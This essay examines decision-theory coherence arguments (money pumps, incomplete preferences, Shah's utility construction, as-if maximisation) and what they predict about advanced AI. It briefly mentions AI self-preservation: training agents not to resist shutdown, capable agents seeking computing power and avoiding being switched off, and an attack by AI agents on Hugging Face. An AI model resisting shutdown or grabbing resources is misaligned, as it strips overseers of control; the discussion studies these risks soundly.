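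Thornley answered that the money pump for transitivity rules out only cycles. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but is indifferent between tea and milk. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a strict cycle. One of Thornley's critics pointed out that a trader can still exploit her. Starting with milk, she pays 10p for coffee and another 10p for tea, then swaps the tea for milk plus 10p, since any bonus is enough to decide between options she finds equally good. She ends up with milk again and 10p less. But if she *cannot compare* tea and milk, she may refuse the last trade despite the bonus, and the pump then fails. This argument for transitivity therefore depends on completeness, as do Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms.

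The AI researcher Rohin Shah considers the omission harmless, because people rarely list every assumption when they summarise a theorem in words. He and Thornley agree that the result holds for agents with complete and transitive preferences. Thornley objects that these properties are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. The open question is whether incomplete preferences lead to losses.

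### Trading between projects the agent cannot compare

The charity director prefers the literacy project with dictionaries, L⁺, to the same project without them, L, but can't compare either with the health project, H. Suppose she has agreed to fund L⁺. Someone proposes H instead, and she switches, since she does not prefer L⁺ to H. Then someone proposes L instead of H, and she switches again. She ends up with L, although she could have kept L⁺.

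Her preferences allowed both swaps without requiring either. Thornley's defence is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. The director turned down L⁺ when she gave it up for H, and L is worse than L⁺, so under this policy she refuses L and keeps H. She does not prefer L to H, so by her own ranking, refusing does not leave her with something worse.

If her strict preferences are transitive, the policy never forbids an option X while allowing an option Y that she likes less. It forbids X only because she has turned down something better, D, and since D is also better than Y, it forbids Y too. The policy could still forbid every option she has left, but not if she knew the offers in advance and reasoned backwards. She would then have seen that every option on that path was worse than D and would have taken D. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)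 reports that Sami Petersen turned this defence into a formal choice rule in 2023 and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

### Whether declined options may count

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump is weak, because the exploiter may end up with nothing more than a swap of one project for the other. His stronger pump uses a rule of caution: do not pass up a sure option for a path that could end in something worse and could not end in anything better. Suppose the director has the literacy project and knows that she will receive these offers in order, with each one made only if she refuses the one before:

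1. Pay £100 and keep the literacy project, with no more offers.
2. Pay £200 and keep the literacy project, with no more offers.
3. Swap it for the health project.
4. Swap it for the health project and pay £100.

The sums are too small to settle her choice between the projects, so she might accept or refuse offer 4. If she refuses offer 3, she might end up with the health project and £100 less, and she cannot end up with anything better than the health project for free. Being cautious, she accepts offer 3. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between the literacy project for £200 and the health project for free, and might do either. Refusing offer 1 could cost her £200 instead of £100 and could not lead to anything she prefers. So she pays £100 for a project she could have kept for nothing.

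The argument needs several assumptions besides foresight:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- If preferences force an irrational choice in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the pump is.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent actually does later.
- At each point, only the options still within reach matter.

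The last assumption fails under Thornley's policy. The director would refuse to pay £200 at offer 2, because she had already turned down the chance to pay £100. She would also refuse offer 4, because she had already turned down the health project for free. If she refuses offer 1, she therefore ends up with one of the two projects and pays nothing. Neither result is worse to her than paying £100 for the literacy project, and keeping that project for free is better, so she has no reason to pay.

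Gustafsson replies that a declined option is a sunk cost, and asks why it should matter to the agent now. His question is about what rationality requires. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) likewise argues that rationality does not require an agent to stick to a plan, because it applies to actions one at a time. But it accepts that nobody can exploit an agent who does stick to one. Someone predicting what capable agents will be like needs a further reason to think they won't follow such a policy. Calling the policy irrational does not provide that reason if the policy saves the agent money.

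### Whether the policy completes the agent's preferences

Some critics of Thornley think the policy fills in the missing preferences. Once the director has given up L⁺ for H and refused L, she has acted just like someone who ranks H first, L⁺ second and L third. These critics even think chance events would force her to fill in the missing preferences in advance.

Suppose a coin toss decides which projects are available. On heads she will choose between L⁺ and H, and on tails between L and H. She might plan to take H on heads and L on tails. Neither choice goes against her preferences, and she makes only one choice after the toss, so the policy has nothing to forbid. But compare this with taking L⁺ on heads and H on tails. The two utility functions that represent her preferences give these expected values:

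| | H on heads, L on tails | L⁺ on heads, H on tails |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| u₂ | 0.50 | 0.525 |

Both functions put the second plan higher, so she prefers it, and the first plan is a dominated choice.

Thornley replies that chance can leave any agent, even one with complete preferences, with a worse outcome than other choices would have brought. Bad luck can do this, but the director's first plan is already worse than another plan before the coin lands. To avoid it, she has to compare whole plans at the start and reject any that is worse than another. Three plans remain: L⁺ on heads and H on tails, health whichever way the coin lands, and literacy whichever way it lands. Each is the best plan for some fixed weighting of u₁ and u₂, while the rejected plan is not the best for any weighting. An observer could therefore model her as having complete preferences within this one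 decision problem.

The model can fail across separate decisions because the policy still allows the director's cycle of picks, L over H one day and H over L⁺ the next. One critic therefore describes such agents as picking a utility function at random at the start of each problem and then maximising it. Thornley accepts that an agent with just one gap is very close to an expected-utility maximiser, but says that agents with many gaps may behave quite differently. How well a complete ranking predicts the agent's choices depends on whether they form one continuous series or are made separately.

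### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument as a way of predicting the behaviour of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to people's. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works, though he does not defend the claim in detail. He objects to premise 1 because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The driver who will not accept any chance of death would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of a crash, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. She gets a safer journey for her penny, so she has not suffered a sure loss, even if her caution seems excessive.

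Bales also doubts that capable agents would avoid every sure loss. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose the three members of a board rank three proposals as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

One majority of a board can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The board's preferences are then intransitive even though each member's ranking is transitive. Such boards may avoid losses because they seldom reopen a decision, which would protect them much as the director's policy protects her.

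He adds that many nonhuman animals have seemed to come closer to the axioms than people do, so greater intelligence may not bring greater consistency. The evidence on this is mixed, since monkeys also violate independence. A better reason to doubt that capable agents must have consistent preferences is that protection from money pumps has limited value. An agent loses nothing to money pumps if nobody tries to use one against it. Exploiters can also use fraud, threats and better information, which work even on agents with consistent preferences.

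Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on improving, say, its financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes many states of the world, so a real system could at best approximate it. Even an AI system that designs its own successor may have a reason not to remove a cycle of preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as a waste because it prefers C.

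Bales concludes that we should not expect advanced AI to be immune to every money pump. He thinks it more plausible that the threat of exploitation pushes such systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations they often face and where someone might exploit them.

### Pressure towards consistency

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also argues that agents face pressure towards consistent preferences, and she describes three ways it could act. An agent might notice that its preferences conflict and revise them. Its makers, or a process that selects for success, might favour more consistent agents. Or consistent agents might outcompete the others.

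In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that offers less than the original $5 one. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the program was trying to get its user a good membership and save money, and weighed these aims differently at each step, it has wasted the user's money by its own standards. That gives the program, or its makers, a reason to change how it chooses.

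Grace expects such changes to be modest. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen will probably settle on a rate in between, such as twelve, rather than acquire a new desire. It would then waste less, and so would usually pursue its existing goals more effectively. She does not know how strong the pressure is, and points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

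AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions that would probably have to hold before an agent made its own preferences consistent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its preferences, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to change. Training and selection could make an agent consistent without its noticing anything, but only if inconsistent choices lower its score or its chance of survival in the situations it meets.

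An experiment could test this by training two groups of agents identically, except that one group also meets traders who exploit cycles and gaps in their preferences. If losses create the pressure toward consistency, inconsistencies should become rarer in that group than in the other, including in choices that did not appear in training. The researchers would have to specify which inconsistencies they were counting. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, which leaves out independence and continuity. The researchers would also have to check whether the agents had completed their preferences or learned a policy like Thornley's. Slightly improving one option in new choices could distinguish the two.

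Preferences may also become more complete for reasons unrelated to losses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers who collect human judgements for training AI systems generally make people choose between two answers and do not let them call the answers incomparable. A system that learns from these data may rank options that the people could not compare. If it does, its complete ranking is evidence of how researchers collected the data, not that agents with incomplete preferences lose out.

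Training can instead produce incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who wanted agents that would not resist being switched off. They trained agents in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer a good short history to a bad short one but have no preference between either of them and a long one.

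To measure whether an agent favoured any length, Cullen and colleagues used the score

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's behaviour produces a history of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that produces each half the time scores 1, and one that always produces the longer history scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores both for neutrality and for usefulness. In simple environments, then, agents can learn to perform well without acquiring a preference about how long they run. Cullen and colleagues rewarded neutrality directly, however, so it remains possible that agents trained only to succeed at their tasks would develop more complete preferences.

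## How the description of outcomes decides what the axioms rule out

The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained had preferences between whole histories of the gridworld. In the money pumps, by contrast, a cup of tea is the same outcome however the customer came to have it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply only once somebody has chosen how to describe the outcomes, and the same choices can break the axioms under one description and satisfy them under another.

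### A cycle that disappears

Suppose an agent with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. If the outcomes are *apple*, *banana* and *cherry*, her preferences form a strict cycle, and no utility function can represent them.

We can instead count "an apple after trading a cherry" as a different outcome from "an apple". Scores of 0 for the apple, 1 for the banana, 2 for the cherry and 3 for the apple after trading a cherry then fit all her choices, provided a penny is worth less than one point to her. Under this description, she has spent three pence on something she wanted, much as people pay for a carousel ride that ends where it began.

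If she repeats the cycle of trades, the outcomes have to be described in more detail. She now swaps her second apple, which has a utility of 3, for another banana. If that banana is the same outcome as the first, its utility has to be both 1 and more than 3. An observer can avoid this contradiction by treating each outcome as a complete history of what she has held. Every trade makes the history longer, so no outcome repeats, and the number of trades she has made can serve as her utility.

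*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, she may simply like travelling in a circle. Even if outcomes are momentary states of the world, she never returns to exactly the same one, because she is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt. People usually ignore such details. Most of us would call someone inconsistent if she refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later. But the second offer would leave her with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one, and no axiom requires her to ignore the memory.

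### Shah's construction

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah uses histories to argue that every behaviour fits some utility function. An agent's *policy* specifies what it does after every possible history. Shah scores an action 1 if the policy takes it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows its policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score.

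This version fails if the agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose a robot's policy takes it off the edge of a table at step 3, where it breaks with a total score of 3. If it turned aside at step 3 and then followed its policy until its battery ran out at step 100, it would lose one point and gain 97, for a total of 99. The function would then assign a higher score to turning aside than to what the robot actually does. In the comments under Shah's post, a co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction corrected this by requiring a score of 0 at the first deviation and at every later step. Turning aside then earns the robot only 2 points, fewer than the 3 it gets by falling. Shah replied that he had been assuming an agent that never stops running.

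We can also build the correction in by scoring whole histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy takes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

**Proof that the policy maximises expected utility.** Whatever happens by chance, an agent that follows the policy produces a history with a score of 1, so its expected utility is 1. No history scores more, so no policy can do better. ∎

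A function that scores every history 0 would also make every policy a maximiser, but only because all policies would tie. Shah's function ranks the policy it is built for strictly above any policy that acts differently in a situation that could arise, because the other policy has some chance of scoring 0 and so has an expected utility below 1.

Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly chosen policy. In AI Impacts' version of the first example, the twitching creature wants to make the right twitch in each situation, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. A rock can only lie still, so it also scores 1. A robot that throws dice before each twitch has no single correct action, but the observer can assign 1 to every history the dice could produce. If the dice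 could produce any history, every history scores 1 and all policies tie again.

### What the construction leaves untouched

The construction makes it trivial that some utility function fits an agent's policy, as long as the function can depend on the whole history. It does not show that every ranking of lotteries has an expected-utility representation. The axioms restrict rankings just as much when the outcomes are histories as when they are simple goods such as fruit. For example, if the three prizes in the Allais choices are complete histories, an agent who ranks A above B and D above C still violates independence, because the derivation of the contradiction does not depend on what the prizes are.

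A policy reveals very little about how an agent ranks lotteries over histories. Shah's function orders lotteries by their chance of producing a history that matches the policy, and treats all other histories as equally bad. A second function could fit the same policy but distinguish between the other histories, for instance by scoring those in which a robot breaks below those in which it stays intact. The robot behaves identically under both functions, so its behaviour does not determine how it would rank lotteries over those other histories, or whether it has any such ranking. As Shah points out, if the world is deterministic and we see only which history the agent chose, the axioms about probabilities do not apply to anything we observe.

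An observer could try to learn more by offering the robot lotteries. But each offer becomes part of the robot's history, so a prize won after refusing one lottery can count as a different outcome from the same prize won after refusing another. To find a violation of the axioms, the observer has to assume that some outcomes are the same across different offers.

### Preferences about things that cannot happen

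The Allais choices also show what a finer description costs. Someone who chooses A and D might say that winning nothing after turning down a certain £1 million is worse than ordinary bad luck. Call this outcome N, and suppose her utilities are −2 for N, 0 for ordinary nothing, 1 for £1 million and 1.2 for £5 million. Then

- A is worth 1;
- B is worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99;
- C is worth 0.11 × 1 = 0.11;
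- D is worth 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12.

She maximises expected utility by choosing A and D, but we had to make her regret very large to get this result. The step from N up to ordinary nothing is twice the step from nothing to £1 million. With these utilities for the money, N has to be below −1. A smaller regret would be enough if the utility of £5 million were closer to 1.1.

We cannot test whether N is that bad for her by offering a choice between ordinary nothing for certain and a gamble between £5 million and N, then varying the odds until she is indifferent. This choice does not include a certain million, so losing the gamble could not produce N. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still requires her to rank the two options, because it assumes preferences over all lotteries on the outcomes.

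Savage's theorem has the same problem. Suppose one of the commuter's outcomes is "arriving late because of heavy traffic". Savage's agent must then rank an act that makes her late because of heavy traffic when the traffic is light. Savage assumes that she ranks every combination of outcomes with states, which the philosopher John Broome calls the *rectangular field assumption*. The more an outcome's description includes about its causes or the options available, the more of these combinations are impossible. Jeffrey's theory avoids them, but its probabilities and utilities are less precise.

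### Broome's rule and Dreier's worry

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome limits how finely outcomes can be described. He counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. One of his examples is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

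With three outcomes, Maurice's preferences form a cycle. If staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering is a fourth outcome, they fit a ranking:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home after refusing to go mountaineering.

By transitivity, Maurice must prefer staying at home when he could not have gone mountaineering to staying at home when he could have. He can never choose between these outcomes, because which one he gets by staying at home depends on whether mountaineering was available. Broome calls preferences like this nonpractical. If cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, Maurice is consistent. If it is not, they are the same outcome and his preferences are cyclic. The same test applies to the fruit trader. If having traded a cherry gives her no reason to value an apple more, the two apples count as one outcome and she has wasted threepence.

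Somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes can justify a preference. An observer who thinks cowardice unimportant would call Maurice irrational, but she would then be judging what he cares about as well as whether his preferences are consistent. If Maurice decides, he can defend any preferences as consistent by saying that some difference mattered to him.

In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier worried that fine descriptions threaten to make the axioms trivial. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X. Dreier argues that her behaviour has not revealed a cycle, because options at different times are never exactly the same. Her choices also can't reveal a preference between the earlier Y and the later one. Dreier calls such preferences impractical and writes, "There is no possible behavior that could reveal an impractical preference".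 His solution is roughly to ask her whether she was treating the earlier and later options as different. If she was not, her preferences are inconsistent. This makes her own account part of the evidence, so the method depends on her being honest and understanding the question, and it can't be used on anything that can't answer.

### Restricting utility to states of the world

Some of Shah's critics reply that his construction uses the wrong kind of utility function. They say Yudkowsky clearly meant preferences over states of the world, not over histories, when he argued that capable agents would have consistent preferences.

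Ngo says this would require each state to have a fixed value and the agent to always take the action with the highest expected total of present and future value. By this standard, the traveller going round the three cities is inconsistent. At least one city must have the highest value, and once she is there, staying gives her at least as much value at every later moment as going round the circuit, and saves her $150 a lap. This argument assumes that she would rather not waste money. Without some such assumption, a function that gives every state the same value would make every policy optimal.

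In one discussion of the post, a critic replied that it is usually easy to identify something an agent should not waste. Even an *E. coli* bacterium searching for food has limited resources, so the theorems imply things about its behaviour that could turn out to be false. Shah agreed about particular systems like this one, but he was objecting to arguments that infer that an agent has goals from its intelligence alone.

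Ngo adds that no theorem requires utility to depend on states instead of histories, and that restricting it to states excludes reasonable goals. For example, an author might want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

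The states also have to be coarse, since otherwise the traveller's sunburn would make San Francisco a new outcome. Ngo concludes that her behaviour is inconsistent only relative to the features people consider important. He therefore proposes to stop using formal consistency to predict behaviour and to ask instead whether an agent is goal-directed, which he accepts is subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident his definitions were useful, though he still stood by the broad argument.

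### Preferring simple functions

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction but argues that a utility function is informative when it helps us predict an agent. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else does not help us predict what the robot will do next, because we would already have to know the robot's behaviour to write the function out.

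Fernandez considers two ways a utility function could help predict a system's behaviour: by saving effort or by shortening the description. Someone playing against a chess program could work through its source code by hand, but she would usually do better to ask what she would do in its position if she wanted to win. A utility function doesn't shorten the description of the twitching robot, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over already predicts it perfectly. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose the action with the highest expected utility would be longer and predict no better. Fernandez therefore suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximiser.

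Shah replied that too many things count as goal-directed under the first test. People without technical knowledge may predict a laptop best by treating it as if it had a goal, but that is no reason for them to worry that it will take over the world. The second test depends on the programming language, not on how much the observer knows. Fernandez points out that changing the language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount. For a system as simple as the twitching robot, however, that amount could exceed the difference between the two programs.

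The co-author who corrected Shah's construction also thought that much of the original argument could still hold if complexity were taken into account. A policy that gives an unrelated response to every history needs an enormous table. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible histories of 100 steps, or about 10⁶⁰, and no machine could store a separate entry for each. Real agents must therefore have policies with shorter descriptions. But a short description need not mention a goal. For example, neither the program that prints "twitch" nor the one that chooses actions starting with "A" has a goal in its description.

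### Evidence that an agent cares about results

A third reply adds a premise about how people build or train agents. Shah had already agreed that nobody would deliberately build an intelligent agent that twitched at random, but he pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build agents and does not follow from the theorems.

In 2026 Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under the post that Shah's objection missed how the argument works. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. If the training grades later results, he argued, it will penalise strategies that go round in circles and waste resources. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories with circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. He thought the same process explains why animals mostly behave as if they ranked what they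 wanted. He also cited an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, which he thought agents with arbitrary preferences about each step would have been too incoherent to carry out. A successful attack of this kind is evidence that the agents could work towards a result over many steps, but not that their preferences over lotteries satisfy independence.

Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that an agent cares about outcomes, meaning what the world is like afterwards. The second is that making such an agent highly capable leads to alarming behaviour, such as acquiring computing power and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. On this reading, Yudkowsky's remarks about training are a good argument for the first part, and Shah claimed only that the first part needs an argument. The two sides also disagreed over whether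 "coherence arguments" should include claims about training, which is largely a dispute about words.

To show that the first part can fail, the commenter imagined a class of high-school students running a pretend stock market. The students want the prices to match their favourite numbers and don't care about ending up with the most pretend money, so they pass up easy profits. Another commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that any who happened to trade more consistently would come to dominate the market.

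The reply depends on the rules of the market, which take influence away from anyone who loses money. In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of those rules. A reward for profit would penalise the fruit trader's circular trades, while a reward for each completed lap would encourage them. If two routes to the same result earn the same reward, training on that reward does not push the agent to be indifferent between them, so it could still prefer one route after training.

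## Whether an agent must compute expected utility in order to maximise it

A reward for profit can train an agent to stop trading in circles without teaching it to calculate the expected utility of a trade. Suppose its preferences over lotteries now satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. According to the *as-if* argument, it maximises expected utility:

1. To maximise expected utility is to have preferences that the expected value of some utility function reproduces.
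2. Preferences that satisfy the axioms have such a function.
3. None of the axioms is about how preferences arise.
4. So an agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it.

The theorem establishes premise 2, and anyone can check premise 3 by reading the axioms. Premise 1 is a definition, and it is wider than the everyday meaning of "maximise". In the everyday sense, we might say that Clara maximises expected utility because she multiplies out her scores and this calculation explains why she orders the coffee. Anna reads the same order off a card, so she does not maximise expected utility in this sense. Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to prefer the wider sense.

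### Behaving as if one calculated

Economists' usual reason for not requiring the computation is that they want predictions. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They add, in a passage that Lopez-Wild quotes, that it doesn't matter whether people know the exact odds, think that they calculate, or show psychologists any sign of calculating. The hypothesis only has to predict accurately enough within "the class of decisions with which the hypothesis deals".

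Friedman defended the same method in 1953 with the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best directions of travel. In the passage quoted by Evonomics, he says we believe this because players who could not somehow reach essentially the same result would not be experts, not because we think they go through the mathematics. The critic who quotes the passage calls this circular and says we learn nothing about billiard players from the analogy.

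The circularity matters little in the billiards example, because we can see whether the ball drops into the pocket and so identify the experts without knowing how they play. We have no comparable way to identify an expert at satisfying her own preferences. To infer from an agent's success that she is consistent, we would need evidence that inconsistent agents fail. Money pumps provide that evidence only for agents who meet traders who exploit their inconsistency.

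Joyce defends the as-if view as an account of what makes a choice right, rather than as a prediction of what people will choose. "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure," he wrote in 1999. On his view, a decision maker may have no concept of utility, as long as somebody else who knew her preferences could represent them in the required way, just as a speaker's sentence can be grammatical even if she has never heard of a verb.

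In *Rational Preference*, Dreier argues that even the advice to maximise expected utility is misleading, because it suggests that utility exists before the agent's preferences do. If she breaks the axioms, there is no utility function for her to maximise. If she satisfies them, whatever she most prefers already has the highest expected utility, so the advice is unnecessary. He would tell her to attend to the axioms instead.

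This holds for utilities that we derive from preferences, but some agents are given a quantity to maximise beforehand. A fund manager may have instructions to maximise expected profit, and a machine-learning system may have a reward that its designers chose. Either can satisfy every axiom and still do badly by that measure, as a manager who consistently prefers smaller profits would.

### Four agents at two levers

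If the as-if argument is right, we cannot infer from an agent's utility function how it chooses. MacIver (2021), a critic of expected utility theory, also argues in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory* that nobody can reconstruct the original decision procedure from the representation the theorem provides. We can test the argument by starting with the procedures.

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one gives 10 food pellets with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and the right one always gives 2 pellets. If utility equals the number of pellets, the left lever has an expected utility of 3 and the right lever has an expected utility of 2.

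A program can choose by using a lookup table. If the table contains only the line "left or right: press left", it is Anna's card in electronic form. With the trip, the book and nothing as prizes, and probabilities in tenths, there are 66 lotteries and 2,145 pairs, so a table of 2,145 lines could match the choices of an expected-utility maximiser with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for every pair. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, describes a program that has memorised the best option from one menu. It returns that option when given that menu, and returns the whole menu in every other case.

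However, a finite table has no line for a 0.55 chance of the trip, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies only to an agent that ranks all lotteries. Some utility function fits every line of the table, but whether the agent maximises expected utility for other lotteries depends on what, if anything, it does when offered one.

A learner that compares stored values keeps one number for each lever and, after each press, moves that lever's number a tenth of the way towards the payoff. If the number for the left lever is 3, a win raises it to 3.7 and a loss lowers it to 2.7. Wins happen three times in ten, so the average change is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, and the number tends to stay near 3. The learner now has an estimate of the expected payoff, though it has never estimated the probability of a win or multiplied it by a payoff. To choose, it only has to compare the left lever's 3 with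 the other lever's 2.

But comparing numbers does not guarantee a consistent ranking. Four losses in a row, which happen in about 24 per cent of runs of four presses, take the left lever's number from 3 to 1.97. If the learner always presses the lever with the higher number, it then presses the right one for ever, and the left lever's number never recovers. Suppose the learner has had better luck with a third lever that offers the same odds as the left one, and so ranks the third lever above the right one and the right one above the left. No utility function for pellets can produce this ranking, because the third and left levers are the same lottery and must have the same expected utility. Designers usually reduce the problem by making the learner try the other levers occasionally.

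A *policy network* is a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each action. Training raises the probability of actions that earned more than usual and lowers the probability of those that earned less. Suppose that after many presses the network gives "left" a probability of 0.99. This number determines how often the agent presses left and is not an estimate of pellets. A network trained on levers worth 30 and 20 pellets could end up with the same 0.99. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether another part of it contains such an estimate. Designers often train a second network alongside the first to estimate rewards, and discard it when training ends. In that case, the training process compared payoffs with estimates, but the agent that now presses the levers did not.

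The remaining 1 per cent matters for the theory because an expected-utility maximiser would choose at random only between options it finds equally good. To count as one, this agent would have to be indifferent between the levers. If its designers make it always take the most probable action, its choice fits a utility function again.

Suppose a bee inherits a preference for yellow flowers over blue ones. In the meadow where her ancestors lived, yellow flowers had nectar on eight visits in ten and blue flowers on five. She maximises her expected nectar by flying to yellow flowers, though no bee ever compared the two figures. The preference spread because bees that had it left more offspring, which didn't require comparing the figures either.

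If a researcher moves the nectar to the blue flowers, a newly hatched bee will still fly to the yellow ones. She then does not maximise expected nectar, but a utility function that ranks yellow above blue still fits her preference. Whether she maximises expected utility therefore depends on what we count as an outcome, as it did for the fruit trader.

### Billions of choices from eight numbers

A choice between two levers or two colours is an easy test, because any single strict preference fits some utility function. Consistency gets harder as the number of options grows, and critics of the as-if view can argue that only an agent that calculates could stay consistent across a large number of them.

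Take 10 outcomes and let every probability be a multiple of one tenth. A lottery then divides ten equal shares of probability among the ten outcomes, which can be done in

19! / (9! × 10!) = 92,378 ways.

These lotteries form about 4.27 billion pairs (92,378 × 92,377 / 2). A utility function for the ten outcomes has only eight free numbers, because its zero and unit are arbitrary, and those eight determine the preference in every pair.

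An agent with a separate, unrelated disposition for each pair would almost certainly be inconsistent. The ten sure outcomes alone form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose a preferred outcome from every pair. Only 10!, or 3,628,800, of these are transitive. If the agent chose by tossing a coin for each pair, its chance of being transitive over the sure outcomes would be about one in 9.7 million, and including gambles would lower its chance of consistency further.

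Storage is not the main problem. At one bit per pair, a table of all 4.27 billion strict preferences takes up about 530 megabytes, which fits on a phone. But with probabilities in hundredths, there are about 4.26 trillion lotteries and 9 × 10²⁴ pairs, and the table would fill more than a trillion one-terabyte drives, while the utility function still needs only eight free numbers.

If an agent gives consistent answers across a range like this, something much more compact than a table probably produces them. When the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a ranked list of the 92,378 lotteries can replace billions of separate answers, and the remaining expected-utility axioms reduce that list to eight numbers.

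But a compact mechanism need not calculate with numbers. Suppose a beam on a pivot has ten hooks on each arm, one for each outcome. Each hook's position encodes its outcome's utility as a proportional distance from the pivot, with the worst outcome at the pivot itself. To compare two lotteries, we assign one to each arm and hang ten equal weights on that arm's hooks, one for each tenth of probability. The turning force on each arm is the sum of weight times distance, so the beam tips towards the lottery with the higher expected utility. It can settle all 4.27 billion comparisons except ties, where it stays level. The tipping is not explicit computation like Clara's, though some might call it a calculation.

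The mechanism that makes an agent's choices consistent can also lie in its past. Clara could use her scores to fill in a card for Anna. Anna's choices would then be consistent because Clara had calculated, although Anna never does. Training a policy network can likewise make its later choices consistent.

We also need to know how much of the agent's behaviour is consistent. A hundred observed choices that fit a utility function are a tiny fraction of 4.27 billion. Camara points out that a program can choose optimally from any finite collection of menus by memorising exceptions, and do something quite different everywhere else. Choices that the agent could not have prepared for are better evidence. If eight numbers fitted to its first hundred choices also predict its next thousand, on lotteries drawn at random, memorised exceptions are an unlikely explanation.

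### When the as-if model leaves familiar ground

If a billiard table is tilted slightly, two players who made identical shots before may start to make different ones. A player who worked from formulas could add the slope to his calculations, while one who relied on habit would miss until he had practised.

The café's faulty machine can distinguish Anna from Clara in the same way. Both have always chosen coffee over the machine. A mechanic then improves it so that it delivers tea 95 per cent of the time and milk the rest. With scores of 10 for tea, 9 for coffee and 0 for milk, the machine is now worth 9.5, more than coffee, and Clara switches to it. Anna's card still has "coffee" underlined next to "the machine", so she orders coffee. The same utility function fitted both women's choices before the improvement, but it now wrongly predicts that Anna will choose the machine.

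An observer who cares only about predictions still has a reason to ask how an agent chooses. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, call the informal interpretation of a model's mathematics its "story". The story of expected utility is that people have beliefs and pick actions they think likely to turn out well. Dekel and Lipman accept that an implausible story can't refute a model, but they would trust a model with a plausible story more in new situations, perhaps even over a rival that fits the existing data slightly better. They also doubt that a black box which predicted someone's choices perfectly would be as useful as it sounds. An economist who wanted to design the best auction for that person would have to try every set of rules in the box, because she would not know what in the person's behaviour produced the predictions.

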